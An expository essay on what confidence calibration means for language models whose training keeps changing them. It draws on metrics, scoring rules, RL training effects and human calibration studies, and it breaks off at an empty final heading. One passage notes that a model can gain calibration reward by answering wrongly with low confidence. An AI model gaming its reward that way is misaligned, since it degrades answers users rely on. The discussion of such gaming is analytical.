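# Calibrating a model's self-assessment while training changes the model

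## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated about its own answers?

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Researchers apply the same standard to large language models, which are neural networks that generate text. A user can ask a model for an answer and for the probability that the answer is correct. Developers can train the model to give better probabilities, but this training adjusts the same network that produces the answers, so it also changes how likely those answers are to be correct.

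In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to coding agents, which are language models that can read files and run commands. For one task, an agent wrote a patch for a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. A second agent running on the same underlying model reviewed the patch and estimated its chance of success at 82%, but the patch failed.

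That one failure does not show that the 82% estimate was wrong, because patches correctly rated at 82% should still fail about 18 times in 100. The error appears only over many tasks. Across the 100 tasks, reviewing agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave the patches an average 73% chance of working, but only 35% worked.

### The report and the success rate

The probability that a model gives for its own answer is its *confidence report*, written c. The network generates this report as text, just as it generates the answer, and nothing guarantees that the report tracks correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared such reports with the probabilities that the network computes internally for its answers. Kumaran removed the part of the reports that those internal probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model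 would later stand by its answer, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance.

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. The *success rate*, written p, is the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that are correct, under fixed settings and fixed weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured the success rate by drawing many answers to each question and counting the correct ones.

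*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges in a footnote that an answer is either right or wrong once the model has written it, so its objective probability of being correct is 0 or 1. A confidence report can still be sensible, like a probability for a tossed coin hidden under someone's hand, because whoever gives it lacks the information or the computing power to be certain.

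Kadavath and colleagues distinguished two quantities. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct, which is a question about the world. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, estimated before it has produced an answer. They describe this as a question about the model. Because a network could do well at P(IK) by learning which questions are hard in general, with no information about itself, they compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, so general difficulty probably accounts for much but not all of the performance. The distinction between P(True) and P(IK) matters during training because a change in the weights can alter the model's chance of naming the capital of France without altering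 whether "Paris" is correct.

### Scoring ten answers

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, if c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means that P(z = 1 | c) = c for every value of c. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A model can have either property without the other, as ten invented answers, six of them correct, illustrate. The last column gives the squared error of a model that reports 0.6 every time.

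| Answer | Confidence c | Outcome z | (c − z)² | (0.6 − z)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Four of the five answers at 0.9 are correct, so their accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. Two of the five at 0.5 are correct, so their accuracy is 0.4 and the gap is also 0.1. The ECE is therefore 0.1. ECE depends partly on how the answers are binned. Guo, Pleiss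 and their co-authors use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between confidence and outcome, averaged over the answers. Lower is better. The fourth column of the table adds up to 2.10, which gives a Brier score of 0.21.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

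Now suppose that the model keeps its answers and changes only its reports:

| Reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5, as above | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 instead | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Lowering every report by 0.1 removes the calibration error and leaves the AUROC unchanged, since the answers stay in the same order. Reporting 0.6 throughout also brings the ECE to zero, because 0.6 is the overall accuracy, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, describes the same trick and calls it absurd. The Brier score penalizes this trick because it reflects both calibration and how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. The constant report has a Brier score of 0.24. Separating the answers into a group with accuracy 0.8 and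 a group with accuracy 0.4 lowers the score by 0.04, and overstating each group's accuracy by 0.1 raises it by 0.01.

Real models come close to both patterns. Damani and colleagues trained a model for correctness alone and then asked it for its confidence on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several passages. It was right 63% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE and Brier score of 0.37 each. A model that reported 100% for every answer would get exactly these figures. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues studied had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw reports into corrected ones, brought the ECE down to 0.01. Because a rising curve cannot change the order of the reports, the corrected numbers separate good patches from bad ones no better than before. Good calibration is easy to get when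 one has results from the same model to fit the curve to, but discrimination has to come from information about the individual answer.

### Why honesty is the best report at a fixed success rate

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote about weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Under his score, a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by stating a probability other than the one she believes, which made the score attractive for training language models 75 years later. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. A scoring rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives a worse one.

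For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. The answer is correct with probability p, in which case the penalty is (1 − c)², and wrong with probability 1 − p, in which case it is c²:

E[(c − z)²] = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

= c² − 2pc + p

= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term of the last line does not contain c, and the first is zero only at c = p, so an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. With a success rate of 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, a report of 0.9 has 0.25, and a report of 1 has 0.30. Some plausible scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between c and z, an honest report at the same success rate would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 only 0.30, so exaggerating would reduce the expected penalty.

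The meaning of p in the proof depends on what information the reports use. Suppose the ten answers in the table were ten samples for one question. The success rate would be 0.6, but the reports of 0.8 and 0.4 have a better Brier score than a constant 0.6 because they use information in the individual answers, perhaps a shaky step in the reasoning. For such reports, p is the chance of success given that information, rather than the overall success rate. In either case, the proof holds p fixed and varies c.

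### How training moves the report and the answers together

Two methods account for most attempts to train confidence reports. The simpler one is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers collect example texts and adjust the weights to make each next token in them more probable. To teach confidence this way, developers have to choose a confidence number for each example. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 responses to each question and set each response's target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong. At a success rate of 0.6, a right answer gets the target 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3, and the targets average 0.6 across all the responses. The targets are therefore based on the model's abilities before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning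 also trained the model on the reasoning and answers of its correct responses, with as much weight as on the confidence. Accuracy stayed about the same in their experiments, but nothing in the procedure ensured that it would.

The second method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model generates answers, a program checks them (for instance, against the known solution to a mathematics problem), and training makes the correct ones more likely. The program replaces the reward model that earlier methods used, a second network trained to imitate human judgements of quality.

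RLVR needs a rule for turning checked answers into changes of the weights, and a common choice is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of outputs for the same question, 64 in the original work. Each output i earns a reward r, and the algorithm computes how far that reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

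Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

This number is the output's *advantage*. If one of four outputs is correct and only a correct output earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about +1.73 and the other three have advantages of about −0.58 each. The update then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

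GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole output and applies it to every token (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). When a model is trained to report its confidence, that output consists of the reasoning, the answer and a closing line such as "confidence: 80%". If the reward depends on both the answer's correctness and the reported confidence, a wrong answer reported at 95% receives very little reward. The update then makes the entire output less likely, including the reasoning and the answer, without distinguishing an error in the answer from an error in the reported confidence.

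In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe calibration training as a shift of probability among complete outputs, away from confident errors and towards confident correct answers. In their main experiment, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 0.345 to 0.358. As intended, the model's confidence reports changed far more than its answers, but the answers changed too.

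Even a training signal applied only to the confidence tokens would act on weights that the model also uses to produce answers. Developers can avoid this by training a separate network to estimate confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this as a comparison, training a second model to assess the first model's finished outputs. On HotpotQA, the second model reached an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, and it could not affect the answers because it had no access to the weights that produced them. However, this approach requires training a second large model and running it alongside the first. The second model also can't be trained until the first is finished, and any further training of the first changes what the second has to predict.

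In the same experiments, ordinary RLVR raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%. Confidence reports that averaged 40% throughout would have matched the model's accuracy at the start of that run and been 23 points too low by the end. A weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because practising forecasting doesn't change the weather. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) ask whether confidence can track a model's knowledge as it changes, without new labels each time. The problem is harder when the same weights produce both the answers and the reports, because training the reports also changes the system they describe.

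## How stable is the self that people learn to judge?

A person who practises judging her own answers might avoid this problem if she keeps giving the same answers while her judgement improves. In the best-known training experiment, people's answers stayed roughly the same because the design gave them little chance to learn anything besides how to judge them.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, asked people for 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions. As Stone and Opel (2000) describe the procedure in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, each session consisted of general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Afterwards the experimenters gave each trainee a graph comparing their stated probabilities with the share of answers they got right, and discussed it for five to ten minutes. Calibration clearly improved, and almost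 all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. Three sessions produced the same pattern as 11. The experimenters never told the trainees the correct answers, so the training was unlikely to change what they knew.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), the same two psychologists retested 15 of their trainees on 500 questions, three months to a year after training. They scored calibration as the average squared gap between a stated probability and the share of answers given that probability that were correct. The trainees averaged 0.0055, a typical gap of about 7 percentage points, while 12 untrained people averaged 0.0118, or about 11 points. Both groups answered about two thirds of the questions correctly.

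Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves doubted that the trainees had become better judges in general, because the test was about as hard as the training. They split the questions into a hard half and an easy half, then divided the rise in average confidence from hard to easy by the rise in accuracy. A score of 1 would mean that confidence rose as much as accuracy. The untrained people scored 0.37 and the trainees 0.30. Training had apparently taught people a correction that suited one level of accuracy, without making their confidence more responsive to differences in accuracy. If the same ratio applied to changes over time, a trainee whose accuracy rose by ten points would raise her confidence by only three.

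Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found a similar limit. They tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after an online course of three to four hours. When the analysts gave ranges for the populations of cities, they began overconfident and became better calibrated. On true-or-false statements they began underconfident, and the course made them more underconfident. The course lowered their confidence on both tasks, whether or not it had been too high.

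Weather forecasters are the usual example of good human calibration. The US National Weather Service has included probabilities of rain in its public forecasts since 1965, and *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports three experiments on probability forecasting in four of its offices. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concludes from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. But Stone and Opel distinguish judgements about an external event, such as whether a newborn will be a boy, from judgements about whether one's own answer is correct. Rain forecasts are judgements of the first kind, so a forecaster's calibration is not self-knowledge in the sense discussed here.

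Forecasters also find out quickly whether they were right. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a theoretical reason why this matters. The argument concerns a set of events whose order makes no difference to the person assessing them. If she never learns the outcomes, she should expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent, so that learning one outcome would not change her probabilities for the others. A learner who is unsure of her own skill can't regard her answers as independent, because each success is evidence that she will succeed again.

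### Underconfidence after practice

Memory experiments let psychologists watch a person's success rate rise while she judges it. *Comparing Objective and Subjective Learning Curves* (Koriat, Sheffer and Ma’ayan, 2002) pooled 11 experimental conditions with 196 participants. Participants studied a list of word pairs and, after each pair, stated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would recall the second word when they saw the first. They then took a test and repeated the whole cycle with the same list, for two to four cycles in all.

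On the first cycle, participants predicted that they would recall 55.8% of the words and recalled 52.6%. On later cycles, they predicted 69.4% on average and recalled 81.0%. Koriat and his co-authors call this shift *underconfidence with practice*. It appeared whether or not participants learned which of their answers were correct or controlled their own study time, and at every level of reward for correct recall. Over the same cycles, practice improved discrimination, the ability to tell which pairs they would recall, even though it made their estimates of the total less accurate.

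In 2007, Finn and Metcalfe offered the explanation that people judge a pair by whether they recalled it on the last test, and fail to allow for what they have learned since, including from the test itself. In *Judgments of Learning are Influenced by Memory for Past Test* (2008), they tested whether this habit could account for both the underconfidence and the improved discrimination. It could plausibly produce both, because past results are a good guide to which pairs are hard but are out of date on how many the person now knows.

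The pooled data suggest that memory for past tests is only part of what people use to predict their recall. In one experiment, 60 participants recalled 52.8% on the first test, predicted 65.1% for the second and recalled 75.3%. The predicted improvement was about half the actual one. On the second cycle, participants gave an average prediction of 82% for pairs they had recalled on the first test and 44% for pairs they had missed, whereas someone who simply repeated the last result would have given 100% and 0%. They then recalled 97% of the first group and 57% of the second, so they were underconfident by about 14 points on both.

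Koriat, Ma'ayan and colleagues (2006) explored a different account of the shift towards underconfidence, based on *foresight bias*. A learner who sees the pair "cats–kittens" finds the second word obvious, although "cats" alone rarely brings "kittens" to mind. Her first predictions are therefore too high, and she lowers them after the test. In three experiments, the shift was strongest for such pairs. It was weaker when participants made their predictions after a delay and saw only the first word, as they would in the test.

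The 2002 data partly fit this account. With pairs like "cats–kittens", participants went from 15 points of overconfidence to 15 points of underconfidence. With the same kind of pair in the opposite order, they began almost perfectly calibrated and still ended 15 points underconfident. Foresight bias can explain why the first group moved further, but the second group had no initial overconfidence for practice to remove.

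The evidence from outside the laboratory is less uniform. *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback*, a study of an introductory biology course, notes that other researchers have since observed underconfidence with practice in several contexts. It also cites studies in which practice tests made learners' judgements more accurate, and one in which graduate students who took practice tests predicted their exam results less accurately than those who did not.

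### Predicting a later self

The participants in these experiments were judging a test only minutes away. Kornell and Bjork (2009), in *A Stability Bias in Human Memory*, asked instead about tests that would follow further study. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw 24 word pairs for three seconds each. During this first viewing they predicted their recall on a test that might come after as many as three more rounds of study and testing. Four of the 12 experiments show how little the prospect of those extra rounds affected their predictions:

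| Experiment | What the students predicted | Rise in recall from test 1 to test 4 (points) | Rise in predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recall on their own final test, which was test 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 36 | 8 |
| 6 | Recall on test 1 for some pairs and on tests 2, 3 or 4 for others | 53 | 3 |
| 8 | As in experiment 6, after a warning that most people underestimate their improvement | 48 | 15 |
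| 10 | Recall on both test 1 and test 4 for every pair | 51 | 20 |

Kornell and Bjork call this a *stability bias*, a tendency to assume that one's memory will stay much as it is. The students did believe that studying works, and when they had to compare two tests, they predicted an improvement, but less than half of the real one. They were also overconfident about the first test, so the two errors partly cancelled, and their predictions for difficult pairs on the second test were often about right. A researcher who looked only at the second test could have mistaken this for good calibration.

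Experience helped somewhat. After finishing experiment 6, the students imagined repeating it with new words and now predicted a rise of 20 points, although they had just achieved 53. In another experiment, students who had completed all four tests estimated their score on the first one quite accurately, so the difficulty seems to be anticipating change rather than recognizing it afterwards.

People neglect forgetting in a similar way. Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004), in *Predicting One's Own Forgetting*, found that people predicting their own recall ignored how long they would have to remember the material, unless the experimenters asked the same person about several intervals. Then the predictions came close to actual recall. Asking the same person about several future tests, as in experiment 6, did much less to correct predictions of learning.

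### Teaching the skill as well as the judgement

Kruger and Dunning's 1999 experiments are the best-known evidence that teaching people a skill can improve their judgement of it. In one experiment, students took a logic test and some then received a short lesson in logic. Among the weakest students, those who had the lesson then estimated their test scores more accurately. Because the test was already over, the lesson improved their judgement of a fixed performance, which is easier than judging a skill that is still growing.

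Their wider claim, that the least skilled people are also the least able to recognize their own mistakes, has drawn a statistical objection. If everyone guesses that they rank at the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter will overestimate their rank by almost 50 points on average and the top quarter will underestimate theirs by almost 30, even though nobody has more insight than anyone else. A milder version of the pattern appears whenever self-estimates and scores are imperfectly correlated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff noted in 1980 that overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones could arise in the same way. The objection makes the pattern across ability groups weaker evidence for the claim, but it doesn't explain why students who had the lesson improved more than students who had none.

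Stone and Opel separated the two kinds of teaching. Their 84 students judged which of two periods of art history each of 100 slides came from, and judged another 100 slides after a break of about 45 minutes. During the break one group heard a half-hour lecture on art history. Another received feedback on their calibration, and a control group received neither. Adding the reported overconfidence to accuracy gives each group's average confidence:

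| Teaching | Slides | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art history | Hard | 57% → 71% | 75% → 90% |
| Art history | Easy | 74% → 81% | 78% → 92% |
| Calibration feedback | Hard | 56% → 58% | 75% → 69% |
| Calibration feedback | Easy | 73% → 75% | 77% → 72% |

The lecture raised accuracy on the hard slides without reducing overconfidence, and on the easy slides it increased overconfidence from 4 points to 11. These students' confidence rose at least as fast as their accuracy, so confidence doesn't always lag behind a rising skill the way it did with the word pairs. Calibration feedback lowered confidence but had no clear effect on accuracy, which rose about as much in the control group.

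### Which differences from a model remain

People often judge a self that is changing, and they do it too badly to offer a simple standard for models to meet. People and models differ only in degree in how fast they change. The students in Kornell and Bjork's sixth experiment improved by 53 percentage points in a single sitting, more than twice the 23 points that Damani and colleagues' model gained on HotpotQA over a whole training run. But the change in a model can be much broader, because a training run can alter its answers across many subjects, while the students improved on 24 word pairs that they knew they had studied.

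Feedback can change skill and judgement together in both people and models, and here too the difference is mainly one of degree. A memory test teaches a learner some of the words and also gives her evidence of how well she knows them. But if she hears that she was too confident, she can lower her stated confidence and keep her answer. Reinforcement learning with a single reward for the whole output links skill and judgement more closely. Developers can weaken this link with a separate confidence network, much as Stone and Opel gave their two lessons to different people.

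*Replacement by a successor* can make a model's situation different in kind from a person's. The trainees whom Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested a year later were the same people, with whatever they remembered of their training. A new model version that continues from its predecessor's weights is somewhat like them, but a version trained from scratch is a different system. Its predecessor's test results don't describe it, and a correction the old model learned may not suit it.

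Another difference in kind makes the model easier to study. A test changes the person who takes it, so psychologists cannot get 50 independent answers to one question from a learner at a single moment. A model's weights stay the same while it answers, and developers can save them at any point in training, so they can measure a saved version's success rate by asking it the same question many times.

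## Which calibration is meant when the model keeps changing?

A saved version of a model, or *checkpoint*, has its own success rate and gives its own confidence reports. Write cₜ(x) for the confidence that the checkpoint saved at time t reports on question x, and pₜ(x) for its success rate on that question. For a model that no longer changes, calibration compares one set of reports with one set of results. A training run produces many sets of each, so "calibrated" can mean at least three things:

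| Term | Reports come from | Results come from | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same-checkpoint calibration* | One checkpoint | The same checkpoint | A trainer deciding whether the current weights give honest reports |
| *Carried-forward calibration* | One checkpoint or version | A later one | A user who relies on a new version because of what the old one reported |
| *Pooled calibration* | Every checkpoint in a run | Whichever checkpoint gave the report | An auditor with a log of the whole run |

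All three cases use the same condition, P(z = 1 | c) = c, and differ only in where the reports c and the outcomes z come from.

Suppose a model reports 60% confidence on every question throughout training, while its accuracy is 40% in the first half of the run and 80% in the second. Each half contains the same number of answers.

| Part of the run | Report | Accuracy | Error of the report | Brier score |
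|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 60% | 40% | 20 points too high | 0.28 |
| Second half | 60% | 80% | 20 points too low | 0.20 |
| Whole run | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |

An auditor who computes the expected calibration error over the whole log gets zero, although every checkpoint's confidence was off by 20 points. A user who double-checks answers with confidence below 50% would have checked nothing, even though six out of ten answers in the first half were wrong. Reporting the actual accuracy, 40% in the first half and 80% in the second, would have lowered the Brier score for the run from 0.24 to 0.20.

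Those honest reports would be perfectly calibrated at every checkpoint and also when pooled. This holds in general, because if reports of 70% are right 70% of the time at each checkpoint, they are right 70% of the time overall. The reverse fails because errors in opposite directions cancel. But someone who carried the honest 40% forward from the first half to the second would be 40 points off. For any question and any two checkpoints s and t,

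|cₛ(x) − pₜ(x)| ≤ |cₛ(x) − pₛ(x)| + |pₜ(x) − pₛ(x)|

The first term on the right is the error in the report when the model gave it, and the second is the change in the model since then. A perfect report makes only the first term zero. The two terms can cancel, as they did for Kornell and Bjork's students, who overestimated their present memory and underestimated how much they would learn. Similarly, a checkpoint with 60% reported confidence and 40% accuracy will look well calibrated against a later version with 60% accuracy.

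Users can also keep correcting a model's reports out of habit after the model has changed. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a large online retailer whose sales forecast was uncalibrated, and whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than it suggested. When the retailer replaced the old model with a more accurate, calibrated neural network, it lost money until the team adjusted.

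### What has to stay fixed

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's success rate on a question from 100 responses, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

All the responses have to come from the same system, which includes the weights, the sampling settings and any tools the model can use. One sampling setting is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Yang and his co-authors used the settings that each model's developers recommend, and examined other temperatures separately. Tools matter because a model with a search engine may answer a question correctly today and fail next month because a web page has disappeared. Two teams can therefore measure different success rates for the same checkpoint without either making a mistake.

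Unlike a model's success rate on a single question, its calibration depends on which other questions an evaluator asks, because calibration is measured across questions that received the same reported confidence. Suppose a model reports 70% on every algebra and geometry problem, and solves 90% of the algebra and 50% of the geometry. On a test with equal numbers of both, it is perfectly calibrated. If three quarters of the problems are geometry, its accuracy is 60% and it is overconfident by 10 points, even though the model hasn't changed. An evaluator who moves to harder questions as the model improves can't tell whether a shift in calibration comes from the questions or the model, so comparing checkpoints requires the same mix of questions.

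### The chance of solving a question and the chance that an answer is right

Kadavath and colleagues' distinction between P(IK) and P(True) has since become part of a training method. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to report confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The target for the first report was the share of the model's sampled answers to the question that were correct. The target for the second was 1 if the particular answer was correct and 0 if it was not. On a set of mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters had an ECE 52.5% lower than that of the best single-report comparison method. Finlay and colleagues note that the first target measures the current model's chance of success, not the question's intrinsic difficulty, so it changes during training even when the question stays the same.

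Yang and colleagues distinguish *capability calibration*, which is agreement with the success rate, from *response calibration*, which is agreement with the correctness of one answer. They prove that, for reports about the question, the expected squared errors on the two measures differ by exactly the random variation in the model's correctness. For a single question, that variation is the term p(1 − p) in the proof that honest reporting is best.

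The outcome of a single attempt can differ greatly from the model's success rate. Among the trivia questions that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct got wrong on one attempt, success rates ranged from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues also predicted the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a mathematics problem would succeed. Predictions based on the outcome of a single attempt had a mean squared error of 0.080, compared with 0.015 for a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations from before it answered.

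Further training also affects the two quantities differently. It can make a recorded solve rate of 40% out of date, but it doesn't change whether a particular finished answer was correct. Reports about finished answers can still become miscalibrated. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence whenever its derivation has no visible gap, and such answers are right 80% of the time. If training then teaches it to write smooth derivations for wrong answers too, 80% will be too high for a derivation with no visible gap.

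### Calibration on sequences that can change in any way

A training run produces a sequence of events with no fixed success rate, and statisticians have studied forecasters who face such sequences. Kadane and Lichtenstein's condition for expecting to be calibrated applies to people who never learn the outcomes. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next day's. Dawid assumed only that the forecaster is *coherent*, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability, and proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run.

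The proof treats the forecasts as fair bets. Each day, given what he knows, the forecaster expects the difference between tomorrow's outcome and his forecast to be zero on average. The running total of these differences is therefore a *martingale*, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and he expects their average to approach zero. The same holds for any subset of days, such as the days after rain, provided that the rule for choosing a day uses only information available when he makes the forecast.

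This certainty is only the forecaster's belief and doesn't ensure that his forecasts will match the weather. Dawid saw it as a problem for the theory of coherence, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and a sensible one would allow for the possibility. A coherent forecaster can't correct his probabilities in response to a bad record, because he had already taken that record into account. Dawid thought the dilemma was harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, since its users would modify or discard it once it was clearly miscalibrated. Developers can likewise modify or discard a language model. Dawid also called it "doubtful, although not impossible" that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened.

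*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that calibration can't be guaranteed. Suppose the chance of rain depends on the forecast x: it is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x otherwise. A forecast of 30% then leads to an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% to a 30% chance. The chance never equals the forecast, so the forecaster can't be calibrated at any value he keeps using.

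Dawid's published reply also concluded that no such forecaster exists. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, explains the result with an even simpler rule, under which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Belot also proves that, for any forecasting system that doesn't randomize, the sequences on which it fails are typical in a topological sense. Dawid had answered an earlier argument of this kind by pointing out that any computable coherent forecaster assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences that defeat all computable forecasters. The two notions of "typical" conflict, and neither shows how often a real process would defeat a forecaster.

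### How a forecaster can guarantee calibration

Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that the forecaster can still win this game by choosing forecasts partly at random. Nature may know the forecaster's method and the whole history, but it has to choose the weather without seeing the number the forecaster draws. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes this as the usual setting.

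According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true". It was published seven years after the technical report. Hart had found a short proof in 1995. Suppose the forecaster knows nature's strategy. She can then announce the actual chance of rain each day, rounded to one of a finite set of values, and over many days the frequencies will come close to her forecasts. So for every strategy of nature there is a good reply. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite two-player games, then implies that a single randomized strategy does well against every strategy of nature. Hart showed that N³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of at most 10 percentage points, and a million days for an error of at most 1 point.

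The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists without constructing it. Foster and Hart give a simple method, *forecast-hedging*, which makes new errors tend to offset old ones. For each forecast she uses, the forecaster records how many more or fewer rainy days followed than predicted. If the number of rainy days exactly matches the prediction for some forecast, she repeats that forecast. Otherwise she finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower followed by too many rainy days and the higher by too few, and picks one at random.

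Suppose the days with a 40% forecast have had two more rainy days than they should, and the days with a 50% forecast one fewer. The forecaster then announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would worsen the record at 40% and improve it at 50%, while a dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains.

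### Why guaranteed calibration is weak evidence of self-knowledge

The forecaster in this recipe makes its predictions without observing the weather. A short program could do the same for a language model. After each answer, it would learn whether the answer was right, then assign a probability of being right to the next answer without reading it or the question. In the long run, these probabilities would be calibrated however training changed the model, but the program would contain no information about what the model can do.

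The guarantee also covers only pooled calibration, so it allows errors at individual checkpoints if they cancel out over the run, as they do for the model that always reports 60%. And it requires a steady supply of checked answers, which trainers have but a user with a new question usually doesn't.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that calibration alone is the wrong test of expertise. If it rains only on odd days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, much like a model that reports its overall accuracy for every answer. They recommend the Brier score instead, because it adds to the calibration score a *refinement* score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. A forecaster must know which days differ to lower the refinement score, but can lower the calibration score using only past records. Replacing each forecast with the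 past frequency of rain after that forecast lowers the long-run Brier score by at least the original forecasts' calibration score.

Unlike the program, a model with frozen weights and no feedback can't consult a record of its latest results. If its reports are calibrated on new questions, training must have left some usable information in the weights. That information may be only the model's average accuracy, so reports that also distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't are better evidence of self-knowledge.

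### Many states are calibrated

A model that is right 20% of the time and reports 20% is as well calibrated as one that is right 90% of the time and reports 90%, so calibration alone gives no reason to prefer the more accurate model. If a model reports 60% and is right 80% of the time, training can remove the calibration error by raising the report or by making the answers worse. Finlay and colleagues kept a separate reward for correct answers because a model can earn a high calibration reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

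Dawid (1985), however, proves in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that any two sequences of forecasts that meet a stricter criterion of calibration must eventually agree, given the same information. This criterion tests the forecasts on many subsets of days. If it rains on all the odd days, the criterion would reject the forecaster who says 50% every day. The correct forecasts are therefore unique for a given sequence of outcomes. But training a language model changes the outcomes as well as the forecasts, and each possible level of skill has its own correct reports.

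### Is the target well defined?

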